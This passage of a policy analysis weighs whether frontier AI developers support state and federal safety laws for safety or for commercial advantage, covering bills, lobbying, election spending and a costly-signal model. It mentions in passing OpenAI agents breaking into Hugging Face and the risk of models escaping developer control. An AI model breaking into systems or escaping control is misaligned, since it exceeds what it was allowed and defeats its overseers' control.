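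Two later studies examine an earlier, narrower federal inspection law, passed in 1891. Gary Libecap argued in 1992 that local slaughterhouses were losing business to refrigerated beef from Chicago and had spread the claim that it came from diseased cattle. In his account, the Chicago packers then wanted inspectors to reassure customers. If so, the small companies were the first to use safety concerns against their competitors. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, in *Arresting Contagion* (2015), emphasize that animal disease was a serious danger that private companies could not control by themselves.

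The argument over the fee fits poorly with Kolko's reading. A packer that mainly wanted to burden small rivals should have preferred a flat charge on every plant. A fee per animal would have cost each packer roughly in proportion to its size, and payment by the Treasury spared small packers as well as large ones. It seems more likely that the packers wanted an official endorsement at public expense. But the law's sanitary requirements could have been harder for small plants to meet, so Kolko may be right about part of the motive.

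The law also exempted meat sold within a single state, so many local slaughterhouses avoided inspection. They had to accept it if they expanded across state lines, which makes the state line a little like the revenue threshold for an AI audit. It is hard to tell whether the law made the industry more concentrated, because the large packers already dominated the trade through refrigerated railcars and agreements to divide the market. In 1920 the government used antitrust law to restrict them.

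The fight over payment may be the part of the case most relevant to AI. Anthropic's view is that pooled or government money should eventually pay for its outside evaluators, which a cynic could compare to the packers' demand. But public funding would spare small developers most of the fixed cost, whatever Anthropic's reason for suggesting it.

### Unintended concentration and failed protection

The GDPR increased market concentration in favor of Google and Facebook, although both had lobbied to weaken the law while European legislators were drafting it. Many of its supporters had hoped to restrain those two companies. Their gain in market share therefore cannot show that they, or the legislators, intended it. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called for more countries to adopt similar rules. Facebook had already paid to comply in Europe by then, so it may have seen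 the law as a threat at first and as an advantage a few years later.

The tobacco company Philip Morris may have sought protection from competition through regulation and gained little. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over the manufacturing and marketing of tobacco. As Macedoni and Weinberger recount, Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, was the bill's loudest supporter, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. The law required costly testing and reporting, and its limits on advertising made it harder for other brands to catch up.

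Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes in 2009, when the federal tobacco law passed, and somewhat less than half in 2024. Its share might have fallen further without the law, so the law may still have protected it. The greater threat came from e-cigarettes, which the FDA did not regulate until 2016. In 2018 Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, the leading e-cigarette maker, and lost almost all of that money. An AI developer that obtained strict rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations could similarly lose customers to cheaper models below the threshold.

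A company can also lose control of a bill before it passes. In the 1880s some railroads supported federal regulation, hoping Congress would legalize pools, which were agreements to avoid price wars by sharing traffic or revenue. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned pools instead.

If frontier AI becomes more concentrated after these laws take effect, the thresholds and the price of audits will be worth examining. But the concentration would be weak evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI planned it, since training costs could produce the same result without any law. Evidence of intent would have to date from before the laws passed, such as a company's own forecast of which rivals would drop out.

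The effect on competition will be hard to measure. The revenue thresholds exempt similar companies from the heavier rules, providing a comparison group that the app researchers lacked. But SB 53's heavier duties apply to so few developers that a single merger, bankruptcy or successful new model could change the industry's concentration more than the law does.

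## What the developers asked for, bill by bill

It will take years to learn who gained from the new AI laws, but the developers have already told legislators which clauses they wanted added, softened or removed. Those requests are better evidence of their motives than general support for regulation, which a company could offer whether it wanted safety, protection from rivals or weak rules.

### SB 1047 and lawsuits before any harm

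California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the board would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the bill's scope by regulation.

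Much of the argument about liability concerned when the state could sue. Earlier versions of the bill let the attorney general sue a developer over poor precautions before anyone was hurt. In July 2024 Anthropic told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would support the bill if he changed this. It wanted the state to act before any harm occurred only if a developer had no safety plan, did not carry it out, lied about it, or posed an imminent danger. Under its proposal, a court would consider the quality of the plan after a catastrophe when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and new duties for cloud-computing companies.

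These requests weakened the bill, and some safety advocates resented them, but the changes would have done little to protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Lawsuits after a disaster deter rich developers more than poor ones, which could not pay the damages, while fines imposed before any harm occurs can penalize careless companies of any size. A developer trying to burden its poorer rivals should therefore have defended the early fines.

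Legislators adopted much of what Anthropic wanted. On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. The support was lukewarm, but Anthropic could easily have stayed silent or opposed the bill. The amended bill still made developers accountable to the state for failing to take reasonable care, which was more than any American law then required of them specifically.

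OpenAI opposed the bill that same week. In a letter, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any provision of his bill. An objection to all state regulation is hard to interpret because a company can make it without revealing which duties it would accept from Congress.

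Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and Meta warned that it would discourage companies from releasing open models. Elon Musk supported it, although it would probably have applied to xAI. The opposition from large developers shows that they do not support every safety rule they can afford to follow. It does not refute the market-protection theory, because the bill would not have applied to most startups and so offered large developers little advantage over them.

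### SB 53 and the attempt to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect AI developers from state laws that risked "bogging down innovation". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures, all of which federal preemption could have eliminated. OpenAI asked for this relief when Congress had no frontier safety law to replace the state rules, as a company that wanted weak rules would do.

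Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws that Congress considered a few months later, but he did not object to preemption itself. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he suggested that states adopt narrow disclosure rules that would defer to a future federal framework, and he accepted that a national standard could then override them. Anthropic's later willingness to trade away some state laws was therefore not entirely new.

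Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the legislature's final amendments. It was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, although they may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

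The committee attributes the amendments to opponents' concerns and does not say that Anthropic requested them. Besides dropping the audits and raising the revenue threshold, legislators excused false statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and barred cities and counties from adding their own frontier AI rules. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At its 2026 revenue of about $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million every eight minutes and $10 million in less than an hour and a half. For a developer with $501 million in annual revenue, the maximum fell from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%.

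The lower penalty therefore mattered most to companies just above the threshold, the rivals that a flat fine would hurt most. Anthropic still endorsed the bill. By then SB 53 imposed little burden, so the endorsement is weak evidence that the company would accept a burdensome law, but the amendments it accepted also made the bill less useful for holding back competitors.

In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. It did not endorse SB 53 before the legislature passed it. The final law partly resembles OpenAI's request, because it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions. OpenAI and Meta both praised SB 53 after Newsom signed it.

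A company can satisfy this kind of law without changing much. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The separate document may reflect legal caution, since a mistake in a statutory filing can bring a penalty. But it suggests that the law did not make Anthropic's own, fuller promises legally binding.

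In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the multimillion-dollar fines in New York's RAISE Act could punish minor technical violations and endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor answered that it would not cover small companies. Governor Hochul later cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for a repeat, and brought the text closer to California's. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result. A developer trying to burden small rivals had no reason to make Clark's complaint, but one that wanted lower fines for itself might have cited small companies to win sympathy.

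CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state measures up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. One would expect this outcome if developers wanted weak rules and had enough influence to get them, but also if legislators were unsure what to require and copied the only working examples they had.

### The liability shield in Illinois

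The companies' sharpest disagreement came in April 2026, when OpenAI backed SB 3444 in Illinois and Anthropic opposed it. The bill required a published safety plan but, according to Munis, contained no measure to enforce it, so a developer could have gained near-total protection from liability with a plan that nobody checked.

The shield could also have left a developer with less liability for a larger accident than for a smaller one, because it began at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose a developer's negligence let its model cause an accident that seriously injured 90 people. They could have sued under ordinary negligence law. If the same negligence had seriously injured 110 people, the developer would have owed them nothing unless it had acted recklessly or intentionally.

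The shortage of insurance is a better argument for a cap on liability or a compensation fund, like the one for nuclear accidents, than for no payment at all. OpenAI told Fortune that it strongly supported better transparency and had worked with California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties. But a company can accept disclosure and still want the shield so that it doesn't have to pay damages. Of the positions in this record, OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is the hardest to explain by a sincere concern for safety.

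Anthropic turned down a valuable protection when it opposed SB 3444. A catastrophe caused by Claude could cost the company everything it owns, and the shield would have removed most of that risk. But experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic probably gave up little and gained a chance to look more responsible than its main rival. The bill's poor prospects are less of an excuse for OpenAI, which endorsed an unpopular idea with only a small chance of benefiting from it.

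SB 3261, the bill Anthropic preferred, would also have required developers to publish a plan covering both public safety and child protection. It would have created a reporting system to inform legislators and the public about catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. OpenAI's bill contained no child-safety provisions.

In July both companies supported SB 315, which requires yearly audits but gives compliant developers no protection from lawsuits. OpenAI therefore accepted audits without insisting on that protection. However, the audits do not begin until 2028, so a company that expected Congress to override the law before then would have risked little by supporting it.

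California also considered trading legal protection for oversight, much as Ball had proposed. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. It is unclear whether the final law kept that protection. A nonprofit called Fathom promoted the bill, so even the original version is better evidence of what policy advocates were willing to offer than of what Anthropic or OpenAI wanted. AB 1405, a separate California bill, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It addressed the auditors' independence, and its original text offered developers no legal protection.

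### OpenAI's call for national rules and the White House Accord

By June 2026 OpenAI had stopped describing state laws mainly as obstacles. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called for "reverse federalism", in which a national framework would build on what states had already agreed. It also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, and preparing the government for cyberattacks and other emergencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* explains that the plan would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law.

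OpenAI's change of view was smaller than it looks. In 2025 it wanted one national policy, but there were few state rules it could accept as the content of that policy. By 2026 three large states had passed similar laws, or were about to, and copying them into a federal statute would have required little of OpenAI beyond what it already had to do. If the federal law also stopped the states from going further, it would fix the duties at their 2026 level. In July Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs work, described the three laws as progress toward a common baseline and presented a national standard as the next step (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

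On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and stricter regulation had become more likely whether the company wanted it or not. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. OpenAI's general call could have been an attempt to strengthen the draft, soften it, or secure the override of state laws.

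On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it commits the companies to much less than the Senate draft would have. Because all six signed, the accord does not help distinguish their motives.

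According to the Greek publication Infocom, Amodei praised the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public. A company that wanted voluntary promises to replace regulation would probably not have made that argument.

### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan for federal regulation, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). It would impose duties only on developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

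The computing threshold is the low figure that Hot Air later attributed to Anthropic's draft bill, so Anthropic had already asked for it in public. The financial tests remove much of the reason to be suspicious of it. A developer that earned $100 million and spent $400 million a year would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act if its models passed that bill's computing threshold, but it would have no duties under Anthropic's plan. A research company that spent $2 billion a year without selling anything would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier but would face all the duties in Anthropic's plan. The plan would thus exempt most startups and cover well-funded challengers. Someone trying to protect Anthropic's market might draw the line there, but so might a safety official, because those challengers have enough money to build dangerous models.

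Several other proposals would burden Anthropic more than existing law does. Covered developers would publish a report on their models' risks every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish its own review, with few limits on what it could criticize. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Such fines would cost Anthropic far more than the flat maximums in the state laws, and would not fall hardest on smaller companies.

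Under the framework, Congress should preempt state law only with a federal system that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", and only for the particular functions the federal law covered. Obeying the federal rules would not protect a developer from suits under state law. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) quotes a June 10 company statement calling for a "rigorous" federal law first.

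Anthropic was less definite about who should be able to stop a dangerous model. Its framework listed options that legislators could combine. An agency might impose fines, forbid a developer to release further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Congress could make the agency go through a court, limit it to violations on a fixed list, or require it to treat all developers of equally capable models alike.

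### What the October draft bill would have done

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately offering congressional offices a draft bill. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the June framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess frontier developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

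To stop the model, the Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order. No other federal agency or officer could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

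Under this bill, the judge could not block a model that could help criminals disable a city's hospitals if the department expected 20 deaths or serious injuries and $400 million in damage, even if the attack were certain. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) made this objection and added that AI-powered fraud would not count as a reason to intervene. The draft took its thresholds from California law, which uses them to define the risks a developer must report on and plan for. They may be too high for an emergency order, even if they are reasonable for that purpose.

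The draft would also have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, all of which Anthropic had supported or welcomed. The draft would have left in place laws on child safety and whistleblowers, along with ordinary state liability law.

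The draft agreed with Anthropic's public position on liability and was not a shield bill. It departed from the June framework mainly on preemption. The framework had called for standards for evaluators, suggested licensing them, and proposed that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules covered. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Anthropic had said in June that a federal law must match its strongest proposals before displacing state law, and its own draft did not meet that condition.

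### Critics and defenders of the draft

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued mainly that it could leave the public with less protection than existing law. The draft would have stopped state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The remaining federal route would have been difficult because, Hashim reports, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

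Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The test partly addresses this objection by allowing an order only after the judge finds an imminent risk of catastrophe. But the judge would then have to weigh the developer's losses against an order that might prevent more than 50 deaths. A bill could protect developers from arbitrary orders without requiring the judge to weigh those losses.

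Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued that without standards, evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would also do little to hold back small competitors, who could buy the same cheap ones. This flaw is much more consistent with developers wanting weak rules than with their wanting market protection.

Bullock was also the draft's most careful defender. He called it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for writing a bill when other frontier developers had not. He noted that it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, since evaluators' work would be ongoing and they would have better access to information. He thought it was weaker mainly in giving the Commerce Department less power to write rules and order emergency shutdowns, and he pointed out that those are the powers a president who disliked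 a particular AI company could most easily abuse. thezvi reproduces his argument in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Hashim, who disliked the draft, also praised its rules on security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research.

The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the federal government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic could sincerely want dangerous models stopped and still not trust this administration to choose which ones. Thezvi was less kind, writing that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

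Distrust of the executive branch can explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, but not why it wanted to override state rules. A company that feared a hostile president should have valued the states as a second source of oversight. That distrust also does not explain the self-certified evaluators, since Congress could have given licensing to an independent board or written basic standards into the statute.

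Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave another explanation, which was that some members of Congress would not vote for an AI safety law unless it limited state regulation, so a bill without preemption might not pass. He said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the draft kept state powers wherever its language was ambiguous. He compared it to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, which also displaces some state rules. He added that Anthropic had shared the text with a few offices and had left out some of what it wanted because newer ideas were not ready to become legislation.

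thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino at length and answers him point by point. A company that circulates a bill is choosing an opening offer, thezvi argues, and Anthropic opened with a compromise weaker than one that legislators had already introduced. He also thought that frontier AI needs a procedure in which the government stops a model first and argues about it afterward. Cimino's account would be more convincing if Anthropic had offered a strong bill and then given up state powers to win votes.

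Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that Cimino had promised the company would revise the draft. Anthropic planned to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. It was also willing to reconsider the harm threshold, accepted that the standard for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever used the power, and was looking for ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Public pressure may have caused these concessions, so they are weaker evidence of Anthropic's original aims than the draft, which it circulated without expecting the public to read it.

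That text is unusually good evidence because it was a private draft that leaked in full. In it, Anthropic asked for looser duties than it had proposed in public, as a company that wanted weak rules would. But the draft also left liability untouched and would have let a court halt a model's use inside the company, which no state law provided for. A company that cared only about weak rules would probably not have volunteered either.

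### Amodei's November essay

On November 30 Amodei took a firmer position on preemption. He wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted by thezvi), with states free to go further in most areas. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that he meant his principles to apply to state and foreign laws as well.

He also addressed liability, which critics had accused him of leaving out in September. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote. He argued that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He rejected the view that liability alone was enough.

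Amodei was defending existing negligence law, not asking for strict liability or new grounds to sue. His position would leave Anthropic's liability unchanged. But it contradicts Sacks's charge that he wanted to replace product liability with regulatory approval, and it rules out the kind of liability shield that OpenAI had supported in Illinois.

The essay's five principles for legislation go further than the October draft:

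- Developers would assess the risks of models they train and use internally, as well as those they sell.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
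- The government could stop a developer from training or using models above certain levels of capability until its safeguards had caught up.

Parekh calls the second and fifth principles together "close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a model even without an imminent danger. Anthropic's October draft had required an imminent danger and a judge's order. Amodei had become willing to give the government much more power, but he was still concerned about abuse and wanted that power used through a defined administrative process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions.

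A license to train, like approval before release, could hold back challengers, which the market-protection theory predicts incumbents will want. But the essay's capability thresholds would bind the leading developers first, since their models would reach each threshold before anyone else's. A follower would be at a disadvantage only if the safeguards were much harder for it to afford or if the agency favored established companies. Parekh also points out that in September Amodei had considered limits on computing for research, but now preferred capability thresholds, which reward a developer for making its models safer.

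Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts thought the proposals were too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The article also reports that Amodei's plan was more detailed and set more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

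Between the October draft and the November essay, Democrats won both houses of Congress. This made a ceiling on state law much harder to pass, so Amodei may have dropped a demand he could no longer win. Or he may have held the essay's position all along, in line with the June framework, while the company's lobbyists wrote the October draft for the Congress they had. The essay is not legislative text, so it can't show which explanation is right. The revised draft bill should be better evidence, particularly if it leaves state audit rules in force.

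In an essay published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI had called for mandatory rules in September, so the omission does not prove that the company had changed its position. Amodei, however, was more willing to describe the powers the government would hold over his company.

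### How the developers' positions compare

The table includes only positions that a company or its leader took publicly, except for the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in private.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for less enforcement before harm, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Musk supported |
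| Preemption without a federal safety law (2025) | Opposed | Asked for relief from state laws | Google, Meta and Microsoft favored overriding state laws |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed before passage | Asked to comply through federal or European rules; praised it after signing | Meta praised it after signing |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Criticized the original fines, welcomed the amended law | Welcomed the amended law | Unclear |
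| Illinois, SB 3444 (2026) | Opposed the shield | Supported | Unclear |
| Illinois, SB 3261 (2026) | Supported | Backed SB 3444 instead | Unclear |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported | Unclear |
| Federal rules (2026) | Strict condition on preemption in June, partial override in the October draft, federal floor in November | National law based on state laws | Unclear |
| White House Accord (2026) | Signed | Signed | Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed |

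Anthropic and OpenAI have similar commercial reasons to seek or resist regulation. Both sell access to closed models, lose business when good open models appear, and are large enough that every duty in these laws would apply to them. Yet they split on SB 1047, on preemption in 2025, on endorsing SB 53, and most clearly on the liability shield. That is more disagreement than we would expect if their shared interests determined their positions.

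Smaller differences between their businesses might explain some of this. OpenAI led the market in 2024 and had more to lose from delay. Anthropic sells itself to cautious business customers as the safer company, so it may profit from endorsing a safety law, while OpenAI would gain little from doing so. OpenAI's much larger consumer audience helps explain why Anthropic alone backed the child-safety bill.

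None of these differences explains the companies' positions on SB 3444 very well. The bill's liability shield covered catastrophes, and a developer's exposure to those depends more on what its models can do than on how many people chat with them. Anthropic's models were among the best in the world at attacking computer systems, so it stood to gain about as much from the shield as OpenAI did. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders cared more about developers paying for the harm they cause, or at least about their reputation for saying so.

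Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved closer together on disclosure and auditing. Both supported the same Illinois law, and both now want national rules. Anthropic's positions also depend partly on its circumstances, since its draft bill became most protective of developers in the year the government banned its products and suspended its models. OpenAI moved toward state laws only after several states had passed them. The companies' beliefs seem to affect how much liability and outside scrutiny they will accept, while their interests show most clearly in their positions on who may enforce the rules against them.

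## What the developers have spent and given up

A developer can endorse a bill or publish an essay at almost no cost, whatever its motive. Actions that cost the company money may be better evidence of its motive, but only if it did not expect to earn the money back.

### When an act is a costly signal

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a difficult or expensive act can show something that words cannot. In his example, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can learn something from a degree if less able people find it too hard to be worth earning. Similarly, an act shows a developer's motive only if a company without that motive would have been unwilling to spend or give up as much.

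Let c be the cost of an act and g the commercial gain from it, including customers, recruits, reputation and any strict law it heads off. Let s be what the company would pay purely to make AI safer. A company that cares only about profit acts when g > c, and one that also cares about safety acts when g + s > c. The act separates the two companies only when

g < c < g + s

Suppose extra safety testing costs $500 million and brings in $200 million from new customers and recruits. A company that cares only about profit will skip it, but one willing to lose up to $400 million for the added safety will do it. If the testing brought in $600 million, both would do it. If it cost $700 million and brought in $200 million, neither would, so a refusal does not prove indifference to safety. A company that takes a net loss of $10 million on a precaution has shown only that it values the added safety at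 $10 million or more.

Anthropic may gain a lot commercially from its precautions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. He also wrote in his November essay that responsible practices attract recruits. To the extent that he is right, Anthropic's precautions are weaker evidence about its motives, because they also serve its business.

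### Federal lobbying

American companies report their federal lobbying every quarter. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, which relays the Financial Times, gives the totals for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent almost three times as much as in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI almost twice as much. Both set new records between July and September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The older companies' figures and the quarterly comparisons with 2025 come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. The limit on Anthropic's 2025 total follows from a comparison in Mother Jones.

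| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Less than $3.53 million; largest quarter just over $1 million | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | No quarter above $1 million | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |
| Google | Usually more than $3 million a quarter | Usually more than $3 million a quarter | Usually more than $3 million a quarter |
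| Microsoft | At least $2 million a quarter | At least $2 million a quarter | At least $2 million a quarter |

These sums are almost no evidence of motive, since a company would lobby whether it wanted safety, protection from rivals or weak rules. They are also tiny relative to revenue, as Anthropic's record quarterly spending on lobbying equaled about 17 minutes of its revenue.

The subjects listed in the filings are a little more informative, although the companies mostly named topics without saying what they asked for. Anthropic listed export controls, child safety and a bill that would make data centers pay more of their own electricity costs. Export controls could slow dangerous foreign projects, but could also hold back the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. OpenAI listed copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information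 with competitors. That protection, like the antitrust waiver Amodei requested, could help companies cooperate on safety or form a cartel.

Some of the lobbying has little to do with safety. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in a year lobbying in California for policies that favor building data centers. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute considers the industry's lobbying "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Anthropic also had a business reason to hire more lobbyists in 2026, because the government had banned its products from federal agencies and temporarily restricted its best models.

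### Leading the Future and Public First

Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. By April 2026 it had raised more than $140 million, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*.

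Election records reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* link the group to advertising in 36 House and Senate races. It supported candidates of both parties who opposed separate state rules on AI, including Illinois Democrat Melissa Bean, who received more than $1 million in support, and four Texas Republicans, who received a combined $1.4 million. The group also backed Jay Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Seven weeks later, he introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan.

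The group's main target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature and was running for Congress. Think Big, a committee that gets most of its money from Leading the Future, spent more than $8 million against him. A rival network, Public First, wants tighter regulation. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the year's primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June.

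Leading the Future then became more cautious. It had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, while holding $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's figures. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how much voters disliked data centers and feared for their jobs. Public records also don't fully account for the money, because Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

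The campaign against Bores is strong evidence that the donors want weak state rules, or none. Donors who hoped to use regulation against small rivals would have had little reason to punish the sponsor of a state AI law. But that law, the RAISE Act, puts its heavier duties on large developers, so it would have been of little use against small rivals. The donors may also sincerely believe that differing state laws would slow useful technology.

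The evidence about OpenAI itself is weaker. Brockman gave his own money, venture capitalists have many other AI investments to protect, and OpenAI welcomed the amended RAISE Act. Still, a company's president is unlikely to fund a campaign of this size against the company's core interests. Fox News' *Trump-aligned super PAC enters 2026 midterms with nearly $300M war chest* reports that Brockman also gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. He said his political giving reflected support for American innovation. The MAGA Inc. gift may have bought goodwill on many subjects besides AI safety law.

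Anthropic funded the other side through Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network. The group has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. That $40 million is about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Sledge reports that the group is a nonprofit, although Scripps News calls it a super PAC, and that Anthropic barred it from spending the gift on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because using the gift for salaries or issue advertising can free other donations for campaigns. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

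Infobae reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, said all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's gift is a large exception. It is moderate evidence against the view that Anthropic wants weak rules, since the company could have stayed out of politics or funded groups that oppose regulation. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's motive is safety or market protection, because either could lead a company to fund supporters of regulation. The gift also distinguishes Anthropic from OpenAI for cautious customers, and it was only about 0.03% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June.

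### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

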